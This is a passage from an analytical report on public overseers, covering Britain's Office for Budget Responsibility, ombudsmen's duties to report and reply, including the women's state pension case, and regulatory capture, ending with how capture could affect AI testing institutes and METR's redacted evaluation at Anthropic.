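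The main difficulty is that prudent countries may be the ones that set up councils. Suppose one government usually overestimates growth by half a percentage point and another by two points, and only the first has a council. A simple comparison would suggest that the council had reduced the error by one and a half points, even if it had changed nothing. Beetsma and colleagues tried to avoid this by using fixed effects, which compare each country with its own record at other times. This removes the influence of any trait that stays the same, such as a long habit of caution.

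Traits that change over time do not drop out of the comparison. If voters turn against debt, they may elect a government that both budgets carefully and founds a council, and the careful budgeting is then wrongly attributed to the council. Kopits raised this possibility in 2011. Timing is another problem, because two-thirds of the 39 councils began work after 2007, many in response to the financial crisis, when forecasts had just gone badly wrong. Forecasts would probably have improved afterwards even without councils. Comparing these countries with others that had no council solves the problem only if the crisis hit both groups equally hard.

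European councils partly avoid the first difficulty. EU law required member states to have independent bodies monitor their fiscal rules, so a government that set up a council to comply was not demonstrating its own prudence. But the EU was tightening enforcement of its rules in the same years, which could also explain better compliance. A council imposed from outside may also have weaker political support at home, as Kopits warned.

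Hungary shows a different problem with counting councils. The IMF's 2016 list gives 2009 as the start of Hungary's council and doesn't show what happened a year later, while the Fiscal Council of Hungary traces its origin to the 2008 law. Kopits left the replacement off his list of genuine councils because it had no technical staff. A study that records only whether a country has a council would treat the two bodies as one. Removing failed councils from the data would also be a mistake, because the survivors would make councils look better than they are. The 2016 edition dropped five institutions that no longer seemed to meet its criteria. Alonso and colleagues have since built an index of how closely each council follows recommended principles, which should allow better tests.

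Supporters of councils also cite lower borrowing costs. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, a submission to Parliament by the British think tank the Resolution Foundation, say the evidence shows this effect. The same doubt applies, because lenders favour prudent governments with or without a council. The IMF blog post *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025) reports a positive link between strong fiscal rules and effective councils, but this link would also appear if careful governments adopted both.

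Fiscal councils have not been enough to make most governments keep their promises. Two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules have revised them since the pandemic, and Acalin, Alonso-Albarran and colleagues (2025) found in *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* that compliance had still been mixed. The evidence modestly favours councils, but there is little evidence on the effects of protecting them, because nobody has compared similar councils with secure and insecure budgets.

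### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain set up its council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), in 2010, the year Hungary dismantled its own. Members of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry, had visited Budapest in December 2009, and Kopits later gave the committee evidence on the plans for the OBR. He also compared the two countries' borrowing costs in 2010, when Britain's risk premium fell steadily while Hungary's rose again after the election. Kopits thought this reflected how investors judged the two governments. It is weaker evidence about fiscal councils, since Hungary was imposing special taxes and taking over private pension funds in the same months.

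A 2011 law requires the OBR to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. A chair and two other members, together called the Budget Responsibility Committee, do this work. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) describes the main protections. The OBR has a right to all government information it reasonably needs, and can require explanations from whoever holds it. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, nominates the three members, and the Treasury Committee can veto both their appointment and their dismissal. George Osborne, the Chancellor who created the OBR, said he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body".

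Only the OBR and the fiscal councils of Belgium and the Netherlands produce their countries' official forecasts. The OBR's figures therefore determine whether the Chancellor appears to be meeting the government's fiscal rules. A small change in its growth forecast can leave the Chancellor needing to raise taxes, which gives governments a strong reason to resent the OBR.

The law also requires the OBR to report each year on its past forecasts. In March 2026 a peer asked for the government's view of the OBR's accuracy. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore replied that forecasts were the OBR's responsibility and pointed to this yearly report, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). A minister who graded the forecasts would put pressure on the next one. The yearly report makes the OBR explain its errors without involving the minister, though the OBR is then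 assessing its own work.

These protections are limited because Parliament could repeal the 2011 law by an ordinary majority and the OBR depends on public money. In December 2025, however, a minister told the Commons that the OBR's budget had risen by 45 per cent since 2021–22 and that the OBR had full discretion over how to spend it, according to Westminster Brief's *OBR*.

### The early release and the resignation

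On 26 November 2025 outsiders gained access to the OBR's full economic and fiscal report before the Chancellor began the Budget speech. The report sets out the effects of the tax and spending plans, so it is highly sensitive until the speech. The OBR apologised that day and investigated itself. On 1 December it sent its findings to the Treasury and the Treasury Committee, admitting a "failure to protect information prior to publication". A minister told MPs that the failure was a fundamental breach of the OBR's responsibility and a discourtesy to the House, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025).

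The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned the same day, in a letter to the Chancellor and the chair of the Treasury Committee. The OBR's annual report records that the two remaining members, Tom Josephs and David Miles, ran the office together, and that Josephs took over formal responsibility for its accounts. The Chancellor commissioned the next forecast for 3 March 2026, so the normal cycle continued. A council headed by one person would have found it harder to keep working after that person resigned.

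Finding a successor took much longer. At a June hearing of the Treasury Committee (2026), the MP John Grady pointed out that the Treasury had not started recruiting until 20 February, almost three months after Hughes resigned. On 23 June the Chancellor nominated Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London and a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee. The Treasury Committee questioned him on 15 July and consented to his appointment the next day. It also warned the Treasury that a future committee would be entitled to ignore requests to hurry. By then the OBR was also looking for two non-executive members of its oversight board, according to its *Headline news* (2026).

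### Answering for conduct without answering for findings

The early release was a failure of conduct in handling a confidential document, and had nothing to do with whether the forecasts were right. An accountable body should have to explain such a failure and face consequences for it, without having to change its forecasts. The risk was that a government tired of unwelcome forecasts would use the lapse as a reason to change the forecaster.

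That risk was real in late 2025. Critics had already attacked the OBR's forecasts and its supposed power over policy. On the day Hughes resigned, a minister defended in the Commons what the Chancellor had told the public about the forecasts. A suspicious reader could see the resignation as a convenient way for the government to end the argument. But the government's stated complaint was about security, and the two members who stayed shared responsibility for the forecasts. The Treasury could not have dismissed Hughes without the committee's consent, but his resignation left that protection untested.

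After the breach, MPs asked how the OBR's website could be secure and still properly separate from the Treasury. A minister replied that the Treasury would work on strengthening information security for future forecasts. Its involvement is reasonable, since the leak had spoiled the government's own announcement. But if the Treasury ended up running the system that releases the OBR's report, it would gain some control over when the public could read it. Independent security experts could check the OBR's systems without giving the Treasury that control.

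The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR as a whole, including its independence, on 12 December 2025. It took 27 written submissions and held four hearings, where witnesses included Hughes and Robert Chote, an earlier chair (Treasury Committee, *The OBR*, 2026). In its report of 23 September 2026, the committee concluded that politicians should stop blaming the OBR for the difficult choices that tight public finances force on them. It rejected fundamental changes to the OBR's position or independence (Treasury Committee, *Don't shoot the messenger*, 2026). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the forecasts mattered so much because Chancellors chose to leave themselves very little room under their own fiscal rules.

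The committee did ask for one new piece of work, a ten-year forecast alongside the existing five-year one. Although this affects what the OBR studies, it seems harmless, because the five-year forecast would not change and the government's fiscal rules would still depend only on it. The committee also admitted that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look. Asking the OBR to drop a forecast, or to use more optimistic assumptions about growth, would have been very different.

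On the evidence so far, the OBR passed the test. Its head took responsibility within a week, its forecasts survived, and the parliamentary committee that examined it afterwards defended its independence. The Treasury did less well. Nothing suggests that it delayed the nomination on purpose, but the delay revealed a gap in the 2011 law, under which the committee can refuse a nominee but cannot make the Chancellor name one. A government that disliked the OBR could weaken it by leaving its posts empty and blaming slow recruitment, much as vacancies weakened inspectors general in Washington. A legal deadline for nominations would help, especially if the committee could put forward its own candidate when the Chancellor missed it.

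The breach was also an easy case, because everyone agreed that the document should have stayed private. A serious forecasting error would be harder to judge. If the OBR badly overestimated growth for several years and a Chancellor then asked to dismiss its chair, the committee would have to decide whether the cause was incompetence or bad luck. Its members could consult the yearly reports on past errors, but many would belong to the Chancellor's party.

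## Duties to report and reply: what overseers achieve without binding powers

The OBR's forecasts matter even to a Chancellor who dislikes them, because the government's fiscal rules depend on them. Most overseers lack this influence. They publish findings and recommend remedies, which the overseen organisation can ignore. Two duties are meant to make them harder to ignore. A duty to report requires the overseer to put its findings before a parliament or the public. A duty to reply requires the overseen organisation to accept each recommendation or give reasons for refusing.

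An overseer can meet its duty to report for decades without anyone meeting the duty to reply. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) investigates complaints about government departments and the National Health Service in England. It reports to Parliament each year under two statutes (PHSO, *The Ombudsman’s Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025*, 2025, title page). In February 2026 an MP asked how often the government had rejected the Ombudsman's recommendations for compensation since 2010. The minister answered that the government did not record this centrally (Parallel Parliament, *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman*, 2026).

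### From recommendation to special report

When the PHSO upholds a complaint, it usually works out the remedy with the organisation at fault. Its chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, described the process to MPs in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026). The office asks the organisation how it will prevent a repeat of the failure, and the answer generally becomes the recommendation. About six months later, the office asks whether the organisation has done it.

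If an organisation refuses to follow its recommendations, the PHSO can lay a special report before Parliament. It has done so about a dozen times in the last decade, according to a summary of a PHSO letter by Beyond the Vote (2026). The letter concerned the Charity Commission, a regulator that the PHSO thought had not properly dealt with its own past failures in two complaints. After litigation, the Commission agreed to appoint an independent reviewer. A special report can embarrass an organisation and prompt MPs to question it, but Parliament has no mechanism to enforce the recommendations.

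The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, works in a similar way but sets more deadlines. She often begins with a "solution proposal", which suggests how an institution could settle a case. If that fails, she can find maladministration and make a formal recommendation. In November 2025 the current Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the European Commission had broken its own rules when it prepared four urgent legislative proposals, and she gave it until 25 February 2026 to reply in detail. Institutions have up to six months to reply to suggestions she makes when closing a case.

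Anjinho's last resort is also a special report to parliament. Her predecessor, Emily O'Reilly, took office in 2013 and issued only her second special report in 2023, according to that year's report by the European Ombudsman. It concerned delays in handling requests for documents. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* describes continuing delays at the Commission, which in one case took almost a year to review its initial decision. So two years later, the Ombudsman's strongest tool had not solved a fairly simple administrative problem.

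### The semiannual report and the seven-day letter

American inspectors general summarise their office's work every six months, for periods ending on 31 March and 30 September, and send the report to the head of their agency within a month. The head may comment on the report but may not change it, according to an archived agency page, *Semiannual Report to Congress*. Within 30 days the head must send it to Congress with the agency's reply, in which management reports which recommendations the agency has carried out.

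An inspector general who finds "particularly serious or flagrant" abuses or deficiencies must by law report them to the agency head immediately, without waiting for the next six-monthly report. The agency head must then send this report, known as a "seven-day letter", to the relevant committees of Congress within seven calendar days. An older version of the statute, published by OpenJurist, gives the head no discretion to withhold it.

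An agency head who expects a letter from the inspector general has a reason to fix the problem before it is sent. The number of letters is therefore a poor measure of their effect, since the threat may have worked best where nobody sent one. Both devices also depend on inspectors general being willing to write, and the dismissals of 2025 may have made them less willing.

### Comply or explain

Some governments owe their fiscal councils a stronger duty to reply. Under a "comply or explain" rule, the government must either follow the council's assessment or state publicly why it will not. British company codes made this kind of rule familiar in the 1990s, and EU governments later adopted it for national fiscal councils. Meta has promised similar replies to its own Oversight Board.

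Suppose a finance ministry forecasts growth of 2.5 per cent and the fiscal council thinks 1.5 per cent more likely. Without a duty to reply, the ministry can ignore the council and hope that public attention fades. With one, it must either lower its forecast, which probably means finding savings, or publish its reasons for keeping the higher one. If growth turns out to be 1.4 per cent, the opposition can quote those reasons a year later.

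A duty to reply leaves the government free to reject a council's advice, even wrongly, which suits people who want elected politicians to make the decisions. But a ministry can meet the duty with a paragraph of generalities. Someone outside the ministry has to judge whether the explanation is adequate, and a council that does so is partly defending its own work.

### What acceptance rates measure

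Ombudsmen often cite the share of their recommendations that organisations accept, but these figures are not comparable because the offices count different things. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives a much lower rate than the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) does, partly because it measures compliance against a target.

| Overseer | Period | What counts as success | Rate |
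|---|---|---|---|
| PHSO | Stated to MPs in March 2026 | The organisation complied with a recommendation it had usually helped to write | Over 99% |
| European Ombudsman | Cases closed in 2024 | The institution replied positively to a proposal | 72% (70 of 97) |
| Public Services Ombudsman for Wales | Recommendations due in 2025–26 | The organisation complied in line with the target set | 69% |

The PHSO's figure mostly shows that public bodies do what they have already offered to do. Hilsenrath acknowledged the limits of this approach and said the office wanted to ask in future whether a change had improved the service, which it cannot yet measure.

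The share of the European Ombudsman's proposals, suggestions and recommendations that institutions accepted fell from 82 to 72 per cent in a year, and from 83 to 67 per cent in cases of public importance, according to the office's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026). Institutions accepted 89 per cent of solution proposals and 78 per cent of suggestions, so they must have accepted a smaller share of formal recommendations. The office called the responses to those recommendations "disappointing". It concluded that a constructive reply is hard to get once a case needs a public finding of maladministration, and that it should settle more cases early.

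A rising acceptance rate may well mean that institutions have become more willing to change, but the rate also rises when an ombudsman turns to milder proposals. Suppose two ombudsmen each make 100 recommendations, and organisations accept every minor one and 40 per cent of the costly ones. If the cautious ombudsman makes 95 minor and 5 costly recommendations, organisations accept 97, including 2 costly ones. If the bolder one makes 50 of each, they accept 70, including 20 costly ones. The bolder ombudsman secures ten times as many costly changes despite having a lower acceptance rate.

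The mix of cases is already changing in Europe. The office opened 31 cases of public importance in 2025, down from 49 in 2024 and short of its target of 50. It gave the measure a lower priority because complaints had risen by 56 per cent, and dropped it as a performance indicator from 2026. There were good reasons for this, but if the acceptance rate recovers, that could be partly because there are fewer difficult cases.

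Rates can also understate influence. A 2016 inquiry criticised how the Commission dealt with tobacco lobbyists, but the ombudsman could not praise its safeguards until 2025, long after any annual count had closed. Smaller successes come faster. The EU's asylum agency had released two of 76 documents about reception conditions in Cyprus, and after one inquiry it released 64 more.

The usual measure for American inspectors general is the number of open recommendations, meaning those an agency has not finished carrying out. The Housing Department's inspector general, HUD OIG, publishes a list of them alongside its semiannual reports. The number doesn't show what share of recommendations agencies carry out. It grows when an office issues many recommendations, and also when agencies agree to them all but act slowly. It can shrink because an office has lost staff and issues fewer. A list of named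 recommendations with dates and estimated savings is more useful than the total, since a member of Congress can ask why a particular one is still open after five years.

### The women's state pension case

The best-known refusal of a PHSO recommendation barely affects the PHSO's compliance rate. Until 2010 British women could draw the state pension at 60 and men at 65. A 1995 law raised the women's age to 65 in stages from April 2010, and a 2011 law sped this up. Many women born in the 1950s complained that they had learned of the change too late to plan for it. The PHSO began investigating in 2018. It could judge only how the Department for Work and Pensions had communicated the change, not the policy itself.

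The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigated how the Department for Work and Pensions told women about changes to their State Pension age. It published its findings on the department's conduct in July 2021 and its final report in March 2024. It found that communication had met the expected standard until 2004, but that in August 2005 the department did not take proper account of research showing that people needed individual information. Officials proposed writing directly to the women in November 2006, but the department did not act on the proposal until December 2007. The letters began in April 2009, 28 months later than they should have.

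The PHSO found that six sample complainants had lost opportunities to make informed decisions and some control over their finances, though none had suffered direct financial loss. It said it would have recommended between £1,000 and £2,950 for each, and wanted the department to provide a remedy for other women who had suffered the same injustice. About 3.6 million women were potentially affected.

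The government replied in December 2024. It accepted the finding of maladministration and apologised for the delay, but refused to pay compensation. The following month, according to a timeline by the National Pensioners Convention, 105 MPs voted for compensation, but the government did not change its position. In March 2025 a campaign group, Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI), went to court.

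According to the barristers at Blackstone Chambers, the campaigners argued that the minister had no cogent basis for departing from the ombudsman's findings, and the ombudsman made submissions supporting them. The case revealed a 2007 study that officials had left out of their advice to ministers. The study evaluated 16 million pension forecasts the department had posted to the public, and included evidence on how many people read and remembered them. On 11 November 2025 the government withdrew its decision on the letters and promised a new one, so the trial planned for December did not take place.

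The new decision, on 29 January 2026, reached the same result. In the UK Government's *Government’s new decision* (2026), ministers again accepted the maladministration but rejected the PHSO's approach to injustice. They argued that most of the women had known the pension age was changing, and that many would not have read or remembered an earlier letter. They also argued that checking what each woman knew 20 years ago would be impractical, and that a flat payment would go to many who had lost nothing. Estimates of the cost ran from £3.5 billion to £10.3 billion, according to Pensions Age's *Government rejects WASPI compensation again after revisiting original decision*.

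Ministers have a good claim to decide whether to spend that much public money. Their claim to overrule the finding of injustice is weaker, because the department was judging how much harm its own mistake had done. Its argument still has some force, since the PHSO itself accepted that some women already knew about the change and that others could not have acted differently. The 2007 study also found that the forecasts had a negligible influence on people's planning, but a routine pension forecast differs from a letter telling a woman that her pension will start years later than she expects.

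The ombudsman, Paula Sussex, wrote to MPs in February that she was disappointed by the refusal and by the government's failure to engage with her office before announcing it, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). The department had also promised an action plan to learn from the episode, but Sussex told MPs in March that work on it had not started. Civil servants had paused the plan in 2025 while ministers reconsidered their decision, as mallowstreet's *Waspi offers to settle out of court amid judicial review claim* reported. The plan would have cost little, so the expense of compensation cannot explain the delay.

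WASPI began a second court case in 2026, with 5,180 pages of evidence, according to WASPI's *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman*. Professional Pensions' *Andy Burnham clarifies stance on Waspi compensation* (2026) reported that Burnham called for "recompense" in June, before he became Prime Minister, and said a day later that he accepted that the final decision had been made. Campaigners asked him for talks in August, when he was in office. On 19 October a minister told an MP that the January position still stood, according to UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026). The next day the same minister estimated the legal costs of the continuing case at about £120,000 plus VAT.

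### Who assesses the ombudsman

The committee that questioned Sussex in March is the main body that holds the PHSO to account. Before the hearing it invited evidence and surveyed complainants. Its chair, Simon Hoare, said the resulting view was "not exactly glowingly positive", but warned that the sample was small and self-selecting. The PHSO's own surveys reach more than 6,000 people a year, of whom 40 to 50 per cent are typically content with the service. Among people whose complaints it upheld, 86 per cent thought it did a good job.

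Satisfaction depends so heavily on winning that it is a poor measure of the quality of an investigation. Hilsenrath said the results had stayed the same for years despite several improvements, so in February 2026 the office began asking about individual stages of the process instead. The change makes sense, but the overseer still writes the questions by which others will judge it.

Complainants' groups object more to the cases the office does not investigate. Sussex argued that the office does not favour public bodies, citing the 60 per cent of investigated complaints that it upholds or partly upholds. The campaign group PHSOtheFACTS replied that the office investigated only 722 cases in detail in 2024–25, less than 2 per cent of the year's decisions, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the group's letter. Many of the rest were probably premature or outside the office's powers, but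 the group is right that the 60 per cent rate cannot show whether the office chose fairly which cases to investigate.

Since April 2025 the PHSO has made that choice by scoring health complaints out of ten for the severity of the injustice, barriers to justice, wider public concern and signs of a systemic fault. It first investigated only those scoring three or more, then raised the threshold to four in November as demand grew. In February it considered raising it to five but decided against it. Hilsenrath's example of a complaint scoring four concerned a woman whom doctors discharged with a kidney tumour. She later developed cancer without proper monitoring and died.

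The ombudsman's office had asked the Treasury for money to hire more caseworkers, and said it would have to reconsider the higher bar for investigating complaints if the Treasury refused. The Treasury, which is within the office's remit, can therefore influence how many complaints the office investigates without interfering in any of them. The committee asked the ombudsman to defend her priorities, which the Venice Principles bar a financial auditor from doing. It made these details public through its questions, but did not tell her which cases to take.

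People who think the PHSO decided their case wrongly can ask it to look again. It upheld 8 per cent of such requests in the past year, and the Welsh ombudsman upheld 5 per cent of those it received. An MP, Luke Taylor, told Sussex that constituents saw this as the office marking its own homework. She replied that her assurance team reviews cases independently of the caseworkers, and that the process has to end somewhere. A low success rate could mean that the original decisions were careful or that reviewers are reluctant to overturn them, and only an outside check of a sample of cases could show which.

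Courts provide an expensive outside check, and judges generally decide whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. Suing an overseer can still have an effect. Before the pension campaigners sued the government, they sued the PHSO over its findings. The two sides settled and the office revised its findings, according to mallowstreet's *Waspi to get judicial review hearing*.

The European Ombudsman answers to the European Parliament, which elects her, hears her annual report in its petitions committee and approves her accounts. *Discharge 2024* (HowTheyVote.eu, 2026) records that Parliament approved the 2024 accounts by 593 votes to 14, with 45 abstentions. The vote is strong evidence that Parliament has confidence in how the office manages money. People who deal with the office were less satisfied with its inquiries, which they rated 3.27 out of 5 on average in 2025, down from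 3.57. The average was 2.84 when the survey also covered cases in which the office had found no grounds to inquire.

### When a reply changes conduct

The duty to reply does more to change conduct than the duty to report, provided that the organisation must answer each finding by a set date and somebody reads the answer. The pension case supports this, although the reply improved the government's reasoning without changing what it paid. Because the government had published its reasons, the campaigners could challenge them in court, and the case exposed research that ministers had not seen. A bare refusal would have given the campaigners much less to challenge.

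Replies seem to change outcomes more often when the remedy is small. An institution loses little by releasing documents or paying an overdue bill, and its managers would rather not explain a refusal to members of parliament or journalists. Anjinho relies on this reluctance when she threatens to put the Commission's delays over documents "in the public eye", as she told The Brussels Times in *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. When the remedy costs billions, a government with a secure majority can refuse despite widespread press criticism. MPs had read the PHSO's report closely, but ministers did not need their votes on the matter.

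A government can also wait for attention to fade. Two years after the PHSO's final report, a committee was still asking about the pension action plan, and Sussex told it plainly that work had not started. Committees could ask such questions routinely if they kept a public list of every recommendation that a department had refused or left unfinished. The government says it does not keep such a list itself.

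## Capture: whether an overseer comes to serve those it oversees

A public list of refused recommendations would show which departments ignore their overseers, but it would not reveal an overseer that had stopped recommending anything a department might refuse. Testing a suspicion of capture therefore takes evidence from outside the overseer's own reports. The most convincing research comes from places where a second person could check the same facts.

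### What capture means and how to prove it

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it mostly works for their benefit. A government can pay firms subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products and fix prices, and firms can offer votes and money in return. They tend to offer more than the public does because a few firms with a lot at stake can organise easily, while each consumer loses too little to notice.

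An overseer that only reports cannot grant subsidies or price controls, but it can offer reassurance. A company that has promised outside checks gains a lot when an independent body agrees with it, and it can offer access and future jobs in return.

Officials can also come to serve those they oversee without any bargain. The legal scholar James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for regulators who adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. A captured official of this kind sincerely believes what she reports, and a corruption investigation would clear her. AI testers and developers often trained together and read the same research, so this could happen to an AI institute without bad faith on either side.

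The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought that people alleged capture too easily, sometimes only because an industry liked a rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they asked accusers to state what the public interest required, and to show that policy had moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without cancelling them. Abolishing an agency makes sense only if the capture is strong.

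Their standard guards against inferring capture merely because an overseer agrees with those it oversees. But requiring intent seems too strict for overseers. A company that hires an institute's best testers because it needs good testers intends no harm to the institute, yet the public may still end up with softer reports. Requiring an effect is harder to give up, because without it an accusation of capture means only that the accuser would have reached a different conclusion.

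### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat offers unusually good evidence on capture. Since 1996 it has required a yearly audit of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chooses and pays a private firm, which visits in three seasons to measure the plant's air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false figures could lose its certificate.

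Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all privately agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of collecting and analysing all the samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They kept 240 plants under the old rules and chose the other 233 at random for a new system with four parts:

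- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this kind themselves, repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
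- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

For comparison, the researchers also arranged backchecks at some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors there. In 29 per cent of audits at those plants, auditors reported a reading as within the legal limit when the backcheck found it over. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less conspicuous than much lower readings would have been.

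Under the new system the share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors under the old rules had reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the backchecks on average, and the new rules closed between half and 70 per cent of that gap. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine in 2009 and fifteen in 2010. Comparing each firm's reports under the two systems gave the same result, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

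Average pollution was also lower at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so an accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

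Much of this may not apply to a single national overseer. Random assignment needs several auditors, and most countries have one fiscal council and at most one AI institute. Central payment keeps auditors from depending financially on those they audit, but a publicly funded institute doesn't have that problem, and its weak point is access. Central payment would matter more for oversight boards set up by companies, though a trust that only one company pays into, like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board, isn't a central pool.

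Backchecks look easier to copy, but they deter best when an auditor produces many results. If each reading has a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89 per cent chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an institute that slanted all four of its yearly reports would have a 41 per cent chance of facing none. To deter the institute, somebody would have to repeat most of its tests.

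Pollution measurements are also easier to replicate. Two teams sampling the same outlet should get similar figures, but two honest laboratories testing the same AI model can disagree because one tried harder to draw out a dangerous ability. The auditors' honesty reduced pollution because the regulator reading their reports could cut off a plant's electricity. AISI has no such power, and most of what it measures has no legal limit.

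### Staff who move to the industry

Unlike the auditors, whose rewards came from their current clients, a public official may be rewarded later with a job. Research on whether that prospect corrupts judgement has produced mixed findings.

The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether to grant patents. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. The link between leniency and the timing of hiring would be hard to explain if examiners simply got jobs at firms whose technology they knew well.

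Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US financial law, across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined private law firms were, if anything, tougher than the others. Their cases recovered a larger share of investors' losses and more often named the chief executive as a defendant. Some subgroups showed signs of being softer, including lawyers who joined firms that defended clients against the SEC.

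David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used published CVs to trace moves between American bank regulators and the private sector. More people left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If regulators were earning those jobs through leniency, departures should have risen when enforcement was slack. The researchers thought a better explanation was "regulatory schooling", in which banks pay for people who understand demanding rules. This evidence is less direct than that on patents because it links staff movements to enforcement across whole states, rather than following individual officials' decisions about particular firms.

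These results are compatible if the effect depends on which work a future employer can see and wants to buy. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that hardly anyone but the applicant notices, so leniency works as a private favour. An SEC lawyer's court cases are public, and a law firm that defends clients against the SEC will pay more for someone who has beaten good opponents. Schooling creates a subtler problem, since officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules gain from complicated rules, whether or not the complexity helps the public.

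An AI tester faces both incentives. Publishing a test that uncovers a dangerous ability advertises her skill to every developer. But she also makes choices that only the company sees, such as dropping a line of testing or softening a paragraph after the company comments on it. Lawyers can choose among hundreds of firms, but few companies build the most advanced models, so a tester who offends one loses access to a large share of the best jobs. AISI has recruited senior staff from two of these companies, and a good tester will probably always have offers.

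A ban on staff joining a company within a year of testing its models would target the patent office's problem but make recruitment somewhat harder. It would do less to prevent cultural capture, which can begin before an official takes the job.

### Capture in AI policy

There is little direct evidence about capture in AI. In a 2024 interview study, Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy how companies might capture it. The experts worried mainly that there would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, nine the management of information, and seven cultural capture through AI companies' status.

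The interviews record what informed people suspect. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, they are evidence that companies try to influence policy, but they cannot establish that policy changed or that companies changed it. The emphasis on agenda-setting still helps in judging an AI institute. If an institute accepted the companies' view of which dangers deserve testing, it could run every test correctly, and a laboratory repeating those tests would find no errors.

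In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine American and European auditing systems, including those for aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity, to work out who should test advanced AI. They consider auditors prone to leniency when the audited company selects them, because the auditors want to be selected again. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the tests most critical to safety, and that private firms audit company governance and run simpler model tests under public supervision. This might take hundreds of public staff in a large jurisdiction. The comparison describes how industries arrange their audits but does not measure which arrangement works best. Being public would also help a tester little if it still saw only what companies agreed to show.

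### METR inside Anthropic

Information became the main issue when METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined Anthropic, which builds them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators access like that of employees. In October the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

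According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on training, computing power and the use of AI in research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

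Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and its broadest conclusions about risk appeared uncut.

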